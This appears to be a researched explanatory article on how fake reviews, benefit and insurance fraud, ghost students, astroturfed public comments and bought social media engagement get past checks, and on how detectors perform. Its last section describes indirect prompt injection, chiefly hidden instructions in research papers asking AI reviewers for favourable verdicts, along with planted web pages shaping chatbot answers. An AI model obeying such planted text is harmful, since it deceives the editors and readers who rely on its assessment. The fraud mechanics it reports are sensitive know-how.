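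Review text did much better in the Amazon study, with an AUC of 0.86, but that task was easier because the model could pool all of a product's reviews, and sellers had bought the fake ones in 2019 and 2020, before tools like ChatGPT were available. A seller can now generate fifty differently worded reviews in seconds, so the old result may not hold.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would stop someone from posting thousands of generated reviews for products nobody bought, but it wouldn't stop the refund deal, because that reviewer has a genuine receipt and can still get a chatbot to write the review.

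### What sellers get for their money

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook. The products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Sellers may buy reviews just when they are also advertising more, so a rise in sales would not by itself show that the reviews caused it. To separate the two, the study used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy that altered the supply of reviews independently of sellers' decisions, and it found that the reviews had a large effect on sales.

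After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This counts against the explanation that sellers buy a few reviews to get good products noticed. If that were the usual reason, later customers should have been happy with the products. The researchers conclude that most of the products were of low quality, although some of the sellers already had many reviews and high ratings.

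A George Mason University study, reported in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), suggests that buying reviews can also damage a firm's reputation and its customers' trust in the long run. This risk may not deter a seller who plans to drop the product and start again under another name.

### Who gets caught

Since October 2024 a US rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans paying for a review on condition that it is positive or negative. The refund deal breaks this second ban even if the reviewer uses the product and likes it. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

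The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, took little public action under it until December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. Its first case followed in April 2026, against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website and that customers had received free or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews. The final order set a $4 million judgment, of which the company and its two principals must pay $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest. The company told NutraIngredients that it had fixed its review practices about eighteen months earlier (*FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims*, 2026).

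A second case, from May 2026, is an extreme example of shared reviewers. Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago, allegedly posed as thousands of local repair firms across the country. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), a reviewer called "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 of these invented firms, in different cities, at around the same time. The company's customer records listed nobody by that name. One of the firms replied to a Lance Smith review by thanking "James". Twelve glowing reviews of the company's app appeared to come from accounts created at a single IP address. The company admitted using outside contractors for reviews and knowing that some of the reviews did not come from customers. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

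US policy is less strict towards the makers of writing tools. The FTC barred a company called Rytr from selling a review-generating service, on the grounds that the service was likely to flood the market with fakes. The agency later set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Britain banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones in April 2025, and it requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide without going to court whether a firm has broken the law. It can fine firms up to 10% of global turnover, as the law firm TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* explains. When the CMA checked more than 100 businesses' websites in July 2025, it found that over half might be breaking the rules.

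In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five review cases under the new law. One concerns Pasta Evangelists, which may have offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. All five were still open in October, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update within months.

In August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered Brand Developers, which runs The TV Shop, to pay NZ$1.1 million for misleading conduct. News Wire's *Countdown timers and filtered reviews are now a legal risk* (2026) reports that staff had praised products without revealing where they worked, including some products they had never used. The company had also kept low ratings off its website.

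Most of these cases concern reviews written by a firm's own staff or contractors, or incentives it offered its own customers. They do little to test whether regulators can break up a market in which sellers hire strangers through private groups. Amazon targeted that market directly in July 2022, when it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. In September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator accused Julian Tung Yan Kai of supplying fake reviews to about 100 businesses, using AI-written text and reviewers paid through the messaging app Telegram, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). Tung also allegedly gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings.

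Osborne argues that governments should put more of the burden on platforms, because many people in the fake-review trade live abroad and warning shoppers does little good. She wants review sites to demote or suspend offenders and warn customers about them. She would also make social media companies block searches for review groups and vet their advertisers more carefully. Platforms may be reluctant, since a fake review can lead to a sale on which they earn a fee. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has not made a finding against the company.

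## How do brokers and recruiters get false claims past eligibility checks?

Brokers and recruiters usually get false claims past a benefit programme's checks by using a real person's details wherever the software will look something up, and lying about the things it can't look up. They need the real details because the government already has records of most applicants' identities and past incomes. A review site can check much less, because it has no record of whether a shopper really liked a product.

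### What the software compares, and what it takes on trust

The US health insurance marketplace generally gives subsidies only to people with incomes at or above the federal poverty level. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, was meant to cover anyone poorer. In 2025, an applicant just above that level could get a standard plan for free. The marketplace's automated hub can check only parts of an application.

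| What the application states | What the software compares it with | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name and Social Security number | Social Security records | That nobody else is using them |
| Income for the coming year | Tax records from earlier years | The forecast |
| Who is in the household | Death records, on application and twice a year | That a family will report a death if others are still on the plan |
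| The client's consent to an agent | Nothing | The agent's word |

Expected income is the easiest of these to falsify. Someone who earned nothing last year may honestly expect to find a job, and there is no record of next year's wages to check the claim against.

When a detail doesn't match an applicant's records, the marketplace asks for documents, but the insurance can start in the meantime. Applicants have 90 days to resolve a mismatch over income, and until recently they automatically got another 60, according to *Executives Sentenced in $233 Million ACA Marketplace Fraud Scheme* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the marketplace. The delay protects honest people whose records are wrong or out of date, but it also means the government can pay months of subsidies on a false claim before anyone has to prove it.

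GAO auditors exploited this delay in covert tests. In October 2024 they applied on behalf of four invented people, and all four got free insurance for November and December. The deadlines for sending documents fell in the following year, after the insurance had ended. As Bagdoyan describes, the two who applied on the government's own website failed an online identity check, then passed after sending counterfeit papers. The other two applied through brokers, whose software flagged the applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified. Each broker phoned the marketplace's call centre, without the applicant on the line, and got the application through. In one case the marketplace wrote to confirm that it had verified the applicant's income from documents, although GAO had sent none.

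GAO's 20 fictitious applicants for 2025 included the same four, and the marketplace at first approved 19 of them. Counting the four earlier approvals, the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog signed up for fraudulent Obamacare plans with ease* reports a total of 23 approvals out of 24. GAO dropped the remaining application when its broker stopped replying, so the software did not reject it. The marketplace later cancelled one of the 19 for lack of citizenship documents.

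The tests are good evidence that people can beat the checks, but not of how often they do.

### From a street marketer to a commission

Lloyd and Strong, the broker and the marketing executive sentenced in February 2026, used their misleading sales scripts to exploit the income forecast. Strong's staff coached recruits on which answers would bring the largest subsidy. They also supplied addresses and Social Security numbers that did not match the applicants, according to the Justice Department's *President of Insurance Brokerage Firm and CEO of Marketing Company Convicted*.

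The remaining obstacle was the enrolment period, because most people can join a plan only during a few weeks each year unless something in their life changes. Lloyd and Strong got round this by sending Medicaid thousands of applications designed to fail. They used each genuine refusal as evidence for a false claim that let them enrol the same person in a subsidised plan outside the normal period, so they earned commissions all year, as the IRS explains.

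Lloyd and Strong collected the commissions. The people whose identities they used got at most a bribe and an insurance plan, and some lost Medicaid coverage they were already using. The IRS says this put some of them at risk of losing treatment for opioid addiction and serious infections.

The scheme ran from about August 2018 to September 2022. The two men sought $233 million in subsidies. Prosecutors put the amount paid at $161.9 million or more in the indictment and at least $180 million by the trial, and these figures are better measures of the loss than the amount sought. Both men appealed in March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cory Lloyd et al*. A related brokerage, trading as Fiorella Insurance Agency, agreed in April to plead guilty to major fraud.

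In its accounts of the case, the Justice Department does not explain what first drew investigators' attention. The scheme left traces that comparing applications could have revealed, such as mismatched Social Security numbers and a long run of Medicaid refusals followed by enrolments through the same brokerage. Proving intent took other evidence, including text messages produced at trial in which Strong suggested sending marketers into Florida's hurricane shelters and Lloyd called it "a killer idea".

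CMS has since finalised a rule requiring more proof of income when tax records are missing or show income below the poverty level. The rule targets the gap Lloyd and Strong used, but it also burdens poor applicants who really do expect to earn more.

### How an agent takes over a stranger's plan

An agent can also earn commissions without recruiting anyone. Insurers pay the agent named on a client's enrolment, so a dishonest agent only has to replace another agent's name with their own.

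About 96,000 agents and brokers were registered with the federal marketplace in January 2026. Any of them can look up a consumer by entering a first name, last name and date of birth, which are often on social media, and declaring that the person has consented. The marketplace does not check that declaration before running the search. GAO found that the search opens the full enrolment record, including contact details, jobs, incomes and the last four digits of Social Security numbers for everyone in the household.

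The agent can then switch the person's plan or submit a new application in their name. If the agent also changes the phone number or email address, CMS sends its notice only to the new contact. Some victims found out only when they saw a doctor, or when the IRS wrote to them about a subsidy they had never asked for.

In July 2024 CMS tried to stop this by blocking agents from changing an enrolment that already belonged to another agent. A new agent now has to join a three-way call with the client and the marketplace's call centre. The call centre confirms the client's identity from details such as name, address and date of birth, which a dishonest agent will already have. CMS officials told GAO that people had posed as clients on these calls. New applications may not require a call at all, so an agent who can't switch a client's plan can try to start a new one.

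The block probably helped. CMS reported in October 2024 that plan changes involving agents had fallen by nearly 70%. That count includes changes clients wanted, so dishonest changes may have fallen by more or less than that. The three state-run marketplaces that GAO examined had stronger controls, including passcodes sent to the client, and the federal government is planning something similar.

Some of the abuse showed up as unusually high account activity. CMS found accounts that had run 600 to 1,000 searches in a day, and others that had submitted more than 800 enrolments, a rate of about one every 54 seconds over a twelve-hour day. CMS suspected that several people were sharing a login, and in March 2024 it began requiring agents to sign in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days. Logins by individual agents then fell sharply, including among agents CMS had flagged.

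In 2024, CMS suspended 850 agents suspected of unauthorised enrolments and switches. By May 2025 it had reinstated them all. Officials said this was to comply better with the agency's own legal procedures.

### How many of these enrolments were fraudulent?

GAO found that at least 160,000 applications for 2024 had likely unauthorised changes. It identified them by looking for applications on which at least three different agents had submitted changes for the same start date. In one case, several brokers changed the same person's plan, all to take effect in April 2023. Only one change can take effect in a given month, so dishonest agents may well have been overwriting one another's changes to win the commission.

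Few clients would hire three agents at once, so the test is a sensible indicator of fraud, but it isn't proof, because auditors had only the enrolment data, which does not record why anyone made a change. The test also misses the simplest abuse, in which one agent quietly takes a client from another. The 160,000 applications it flagged were 1.5% of the relevant total, up from 30,000, or 0.4%, the year before.

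Other figures from the same audit need similar care:

- Nearly 66,000 Social Security numbers were used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised insurance in 2024. (The testimony's own summary says nearly 68,000.) In 2023 one number was attached to more than 125 policies. Identity theft can cause this, and so can a typing error. CMS deliberately allows repeated numbers so that a thief's enrolment doesn't lock out the number's real owner.
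- More than 58,000 numbers that received subsidies in 2023 matched death records. In about 7,000 cases the match included a name or birth date as well, and the recorded death came before the enrolment.
- GAO could find no sign that enrollees had settled up over $21 billion of 2023 subsidies on their tax returns, as the law requires. Some of them would have turned out to be eligible for every dollar.

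Between January and August 2024, CMS also received about 275,000 complaints about enrolments or plan changes made without consent. People complain only if they notice, and those on free plans get no monthly bill to alert them.

The largest estimate comes from the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group, which argued in 2025 that 6.4 million people were improperly enrolled. It compared the number of enrollees who reported incomes just above the poverty level with the number of people in that range according to census surveys. A large gap is suspicious, but some of it may come from honest people guessing wrong, because the surveys cover past income and marketplace applications require a forecast. The method also can't separate clients who lied from clients whose brokers lied for them.

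The weakness is older than the more generous subsidies introduced in 2021, which Republicans in Congress have blamed, as the Washington Examiner reports. Free plans do make the fraud easier, for the reason just given, but Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) points out that GAO had run similar tests before the increase. Bagdoyan describes the earlier results as generally consistent with the new ones. Lloyd and Strong also started before the increase, in 2018. The subsidies alone can't explain why likely unauthorised changes rose fivefold between 2023 and 2024, since the same subsidy rules applied in both years.

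### Students who never enrolled

On October 29, 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against five people accused of collecting student aid for "ghost students", who exist only in college records. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) explains that the fraudsters bought personal data, preferring data on people who had gone straight from high school to work. These people had no college history, so the Education Department had nothing to compare the new applications with.

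The fraudsters filed the standard federal aid form in the stolen name and applied to colleges, including community colleges. Once a college accepted the "student", the aid went first to the college for tuition and fees. The rest, a refund meant for living costs, went to a bank account the fraudsters controlled. The Justice Department says dozens of Americans opened accounts to receive such money.

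A fake student also has to stay enrolled until the refund arrives. Participation used to be a second check on whether a student was real, because a teacher might notice that someone never handed in any work. Participation is now easy to fake with AI. Prosecutors say the fraudsters used it to fill in applications, complete coursework and, in some cases, imitate a person attending an online class.

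The money was harder to disguise. One defendant allegedly received more than 700 refunds, worth about $1.44 million, through accounts at several banks and other institutions. *DOJ Makes Arrests in FAFSA “Ghost Student” Scheme* (Knott, 2026) reports that another person was linked to more than 300 fake student accounts and over $1 million across five years. A college that paid one of these refunds would have seen what looked like an ordinary student and bank account. The Education Department's inspector general, who could look across colleges, spotted unusual patterns, and the FBI then followed the payments to accounts in the US and abroad. Investigators seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency from a Kenyan account.

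A person who received the money did not necessarily organise the fraud. *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the five defendants are accused of conspiring with foreign nationals in what appear to be separate schemes, worth $2.9 million in total. Some of them may have been intermediaries who lent their accounts for a share of the money. When the charges were announced, none of the allegations had been tested at trial. The Nebraska defendant, who faces ten charges (Adcox, 2026, *Lincoln Man Faces Federal Charges in Student Aid Fraud Investigation*), had pleaded not guilty, and the three in New Jersey had not yet entered pleas.

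Detection used to be easier, as an older case from Texas shows. Emmanuel Finnih, a professor, filed more than 100 false aid applications in other people's names over about five years. According to the Justice Department, he used addresses, phone numbers and email accounts that he controlled so that colleges would write to him instead of the supposed students. Sorting the applications by phone number could have exposed them. New email addresses cost almost nothing, so a more careful fraudster can use a different one for each supposed student. The refunds still have to be sent to someone, however.

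Estimates of total losses range from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions, mainly because they count different things. The FBI has identified more than $32 million in losses from similar schemes and believes the real figure is substantially higher. The Education Department has found 830,000 aid accounts that may be fraudulent, and the Justice Department estimates that losses would be almost $130 million if all of them were ghosts. That is about $157 an account, while refunds in the $1.44 million case averaged around $2,000, so the estimate seems to assume that most of the suspicious accounts never produced a payment.

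The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers after millions stolen* (2026) reports that investigators estimate the cost at about $200 million, and ABC News quotes officials who put it at hundreds of millions a year. The Department of Education (2025) says it prevented more than $1 billion in student aid fraud in 2025. That figure counts aid it did not pay, and some of the applicants it stopped may have been real students who gave up when asked for more proof of identity.

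California's community colleges identified nearly a third of their 2024 applicants as fraudulent, according to Good Morning America. The figure counts applications, and one person with a script can send thousands, so it is a good indication of how much work colleges have to do to find their real students but a poor measure of how much money was lost.

### Real patients, false treatment

Most of the patients used in Arizona's sober-living fraud were eligible for Medicaid, the programme that paid. Recruiters approached Native Americans on reservations and on the streets of Phoenix and offered them a place in a sober-living home, a shared house for people recovering from addiction. Outpatient clinics paid some of the homes for supplying residents, then billed the state's Medicaid agency for counselling that often never took place.

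An eligibility check was little use here because the patient was real and usually had the right coverage, and the software had no record of what happened in a counselling room. The state's American Indian Health Program paid clinics directly, and for some services it paid a percentage of what the clinic charged, so a clinic could raise its income by raising its price.

The fraud was visible in the programme's total payments for outpatient behavioural health, which rose from $53.5 million in 2019 to $668 million in 2022, according to figures reported by the Associated Press. No plausible increase in addiction could explain that rise, although each claim might have passed on its own. When officials looked at individual claims, they found clinics billing for overlapping sessions, for impossible numbers of hours in a day and for patients who had died.

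Some of the clinics also used the same billing company. In June 2025 federal prosecutors charged Farrukh Jarar Ali, whose company ProMD Solutions handled billing for dozens of clinics, over claims worth about $650 million. If the allegations are true, one firm was behind bills that reached the state under many names.

The consequences could be fatal for patients. Some residents said the homes let them drink and use drugs, or even supplied the alcohol and drugs, since a resident who recovered would no longer bring in money. ProPublica and the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting found that at least 40 Native Americans living in Phoenix-area sober homes and treatment facilities died between spring 2022 and summer 2024.

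In May 2023 the state began suspending payments to providers it suspected of fraud, eventually more than 300 of them. Federal rules generally require a state to stop paying once it finds an allegation of fraud credible, a standard well short of proof. Homes closed at short notice and put residents out, some of them far from their families with no phone or way back. The state opened a helpline and paid for temporary rooms, but this help lagged behind the closures.

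The suspensions also hurt honest providers. A clinic that treats mainly Medicaid patients loses most of its income the day a suspension starts, and it may have to lay off staff before it can answer the allegation. Arizona later lifted some of the suspensions, but too late for any clinic that had already closed. The state had good reason to act quickly, because it was losing so much money and some of the homes were dangerous, but it was much less prepared for what would happen to the residents.

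Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has estimated the loss at up to $2.8 billion. Earlier official estimates were closer to $2 billion or $2.5 billion. These are estimates of the whole fraud, not totals established case by case in court.

### Claim factories in north London

Britain's largest known benefit fraud combined real claimants, stolen identities and forged documents. Five Bulgarians ran what prosecutors called "benefit factories" in Wood Green, north London, which they presented as places to get help with claims. Between 2016 and 2021 the group submitted thousands of false claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and obtained £53.9 million. All five pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 a court sentenced them to between three and eight years in prison.

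Universal Credit checks employees' wages automatically against tax data, but that data can't show whether somebody rents a particular flat. The group filled such gaps with forged tenancy agreements and forged letters from landlords, employers and doctors. When officials rejected a claim, the group changed it and tried again until it went through, learning from each refusal what the check required. Police who searched the premises found packs of forged documents ready for use, which tied separate claimants to one workshop far more firmly than any single application could have.

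British officials also come closer to measuring benefit fraud as a whole, because they investigate a random sample of claims in detail each year. For 2023–24 they estimated that 12.4% of Universal Credit spending was overpaid, mostly through fraud. This figure depends partly on judgement, since officials count some claims as fraudulent when the claimant fails to cooperate with the review. It also covers every kind of false claim, from a gang's forged tenancy to a cleaner who doesn't mention a few hours' work, so it doesn't show how much of the money went to organisers.

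## How do paid crowds and planted text reach systems that weigh opinions?

A benefits office can compare a claimed income with tax records, but a regulator has no record of what people think. When someone writes in to oppose a new rule, the regulator can check at most whether that person exists and meant to send the message. A principal can therefore hire or invent a crowd. If a language model reads the submissions, a principal can also plant text that changes what the model reports.

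Crowds matter because most of these systems count something. Social media platforms count likes and comments when they decide what to show. An agency's staff may sort thousands of emails into themes, or have a language model do it, and then tell the board how many people raised each one.

### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped American internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General*.

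A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission in favour of keeping its net neutrality rules. This was a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many to gain weight in a system that counts participants. Another 1.6 million comments on the same side came from a source that investigators did not identify.

On the other side, an industry group called Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the group hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, to attract commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, the firms copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had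 agreed to take part. One firm used details that thieves had stolen in a data breach and posted online.

The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. The campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. The intermediaries therefore gave the companies legal protection and also supplied the comments. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more suppliers of fake comments later agreed to pay $615,000.

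Internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. That suggests the chairman already favoured it, so the comments may have made the decision easier to defend without changing it.

### Letters to California's air regulators

A more recent campaign may have changed a decision. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on a proposal to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the proposal 7–5.

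The volume made staff suspicious, and so did the emails themselves. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

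Those three replies are good evidence that some of the emails were false, but they are not much help in estimating how many. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of false emails could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The five were not a random sample, since people who had never written may have been more likely to reply because they were alarmed, or less likely because they mistook the agency's message for spam.

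It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign, has a stronger headline than its reporting supports. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the firm did not use AI on this campaign and contacted more than half a million people. If that number is right, roughly one in 25 sent a message, which would be a good but not impossible response rate.

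Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board also faced pressure from about 250 people who joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Still, the vote would have tied if one member had changed sides.

The air regulator for the San Francisco Bay Area received similar emails through another platform, Speak4. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent without the named person's consent. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that the emails went privately to board members, so the public could not see them. The Sierra Club supports the rules that the emails opposed, but that doesn't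 affect the Chronicle's count.

Staff later recommended delaying the Bay Area's rule on gas water heaters by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron gave about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the campaign. The payment doesn't prove that Chevron sponsored the 85 emails, because they were already public in March, before that quarter began, and the council would not explain what the money was for.

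Other local governments have had similar trouble. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes calls for a crackdown after officials received apparently fake objections to renewable energy. In Knoxville, Tennessee, the camera company Flock got help from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that uses AI to rally public support. Sledge's *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (2026) reports that critics accuse the group of *astroturfing*, or presenting a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous one. Rallying people who sincerely agree is ordinary politics, though, even when a company benefits.

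In both California and North Carolina, asking the people whose names were on the emails proved the forgery, while software helped less. Planning Magazine reports that the South Coast agency examined language patterns and metadata, which made the emails look suspect but did not prove that AI had written them.

Whether AI wrote a comment is often a poor test of whether the comment is genuine, since a person can forge a letter without AI. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and drafts letters and speeches for residents. It could swamp planning offices, but a resident who uses it to oppose a building next door is expressing a real opinion.

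California's new law, SB 1159, deals with only part of this. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) records that it became law on September 30 and that AI systems no longer count as a "person" under several laws on public participation. That may help against software that files comments or records requests by itself, but it helps less when a consultant sends emails in the names of real residents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, reports that two civil liberties groups objected that the bill created barriers for the public while doing little about fraud. The committee proposed protecting people's right to use AI in their own comments and making it unlawful to pretend that a real person had taken part. That ban fits the California cases much better than the change to the definition of "person" does.

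### What fake engagement costs

On social media, a principal can buy a ready-made crowd. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, buys one every year to test the platforms. In its latest test, from September to November 2025, researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that 30,011 fake accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views.

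A ready-made account on Instagram or X cost about one euro cent, while one on the Russian network VKontakte cost about 70 cents. Ten euros could buy 156,000 views on X.

Because the researchers had ordered the engagement, they knew what the platforms ought to remove.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Fake engagement still there after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
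| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But a platform can delete an account and leave its likes in place. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts but kept most of their engagement, and Bluesky removed over half the accounts but none of the engagement. For a system that ranks posts by engagement, the share of fake engagement removed matters more than the share of fake accounts removed.

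Removal can also come too late. The sellers delivered about three quarters of their orders within 72 hours, and a post may reach most of its audience in that time. The share was down from 96% in 2024, which suggests that the platforms have made the sellers' work harder. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported. The test did not measure whether the purchases moved posts up anyone's feed.

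The researchers also ran ads, using ready-made advertising accounts they bought for most of the platforms and one they set up themselves for X. They spent about €130 on campaigns that brought 206,234 views and 200 likes, and another €121 on 17,442 fake comments under the ads, for a total of about €252. The sellers supplied the comments, but the views came from the platforms showing the ads to their users, so many of the viewers may have been real people. Instagram let through more than three times the number of comments ordered, X about a quarter, YouTube about a fifth, Facebook under 1% and TikTok none.

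The same sellers' accounts also promoted cryptocurrency scams, politicians in India and praise for China's military. Because anyone can rent these accounts, they are little help in identifying who is behind a particular campaign. Payments were not much more useful, as Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could trace only four of the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments all the way to a seller.

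### Can detectors find AI-run personas?

A principal who wants to influence a debate needs accounts that can write posts, because bought likes are too crude. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which a language model wrote posts, other tools made pictures and videos, and software published them through fake accounts on every platform tested. After setup, the system ran without human help.

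Cyabra, a detection company that contributed to the report, finds that newer fake accounts spend less time promoting one another. They leave short, relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, which real people already read. Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake in discussions of a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025. That figure relies on Cyabra's own judgement.

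Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem in *TeleTwin* by creating the fake channels themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram, mostly about international conflicts, and added invented channels to the data without posting anything on Telegram. A language model gave each invented channel the style of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts a day pushing a fictional story. The researchers made 20 versions of the campaign, with 5, 10 or 20 channels each.

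Their detectors counted how often two channels published matching posts, then adjusted for how much each channel published:

*w* = *c* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Here *c* is the number of matches, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two channels' numbers of original posts. If two campaign channels each publish 14 posts a day and four match, their score is 4/14, or 0.29. Two news channels that each publish 200 posts a day and match on 20 score only 0.10. Without this adjustment, big news channels covering the same events ranked above the campaign. A channel's final score was the sum of its five strongest links.

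Simple detectors worked only on simple campaigns. Searching for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once the model reworded each post. Searching for posts published at the same moment failed when the channels spread them over six hours, and searching for shared links failed when the posts contained none.

A detector that compared meaning did much better. It used a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, even across languages. When each channel pushed the story four times a day, the detector separated the campaign from the real channels almost perfectly, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

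Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. With one vague story post a day, written in each channel's own voice, the detector still had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it usually scored a campaign channel above a real one. But real channels greatly outnumbered fake ones, and on average only 0.3 of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, an analyst would also have had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, which is about 32 channels if all 195 were active.

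Those false positives were also unevenly distributed. The detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small. The researchers could not tell which real channels were coordinating, so a few of the flags counted as false positives may have been correct. Even so, a platform that used this detector to remove quiet campaigns would affect some political communities much more than others.

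Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model ran the ordinary channels too. The detector that compared meaning did little better than chance there. Because one model wrote all the simulated channels, they resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, and the campaign no longer stood out. Real people's writing is more varied, but the difference may shrink as more people write with AI.

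When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, some repeated its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of these as members of the campaign. A detector could make the same mistake with a real person who passes on the principal's message because a campaign has persuaded them that it is true.

### Text planted for an AI reader

Unlike a paid crowd, which needs many inputs, a planted text may need only one, so a detector that compares inputs with one another cannot find it.

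Planted text can work because a language model receives its task and the document it is assessing as one run of text. Developers train models to treat the document only as material to assess, but the training is imperfect, and a sentence in the document that reads like an instruction can change the answer. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* because the person who writes the instruction need not use the model, since someone else gives it the document later.

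In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict, hidden from human readers, in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. That defence is weak, because a trap only has to reveal that the reviewer used a chatbot, whereas a request for praise helps the author if it works.

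Peer review depends on reviewers being independent of authors. If the instruction works, the reviewer becomes an intermediary, probably without knowing it, and the editor receives what looks like an outside expert's opinion but came partly from the author.

The discovery proved that authors had tried this, but didn't show that it had got any paper accepted. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect and found that hidden text raised the scores that language models gave. In their simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%, so honest authors can lose places to manipulators. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the size of the effect may differ now.

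Planted text can influence a chatbot without containing instructions. Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and summarising what they find, so a principal can publish pages for them to find. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, websites of unknown origin posed as local news and promoted Democratic candidates in important House races. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's responses drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A congressional race may get little local coverage, which would make it easier for a new site to appear in a chatbot's answer, though that answer might not change anyone's vote.

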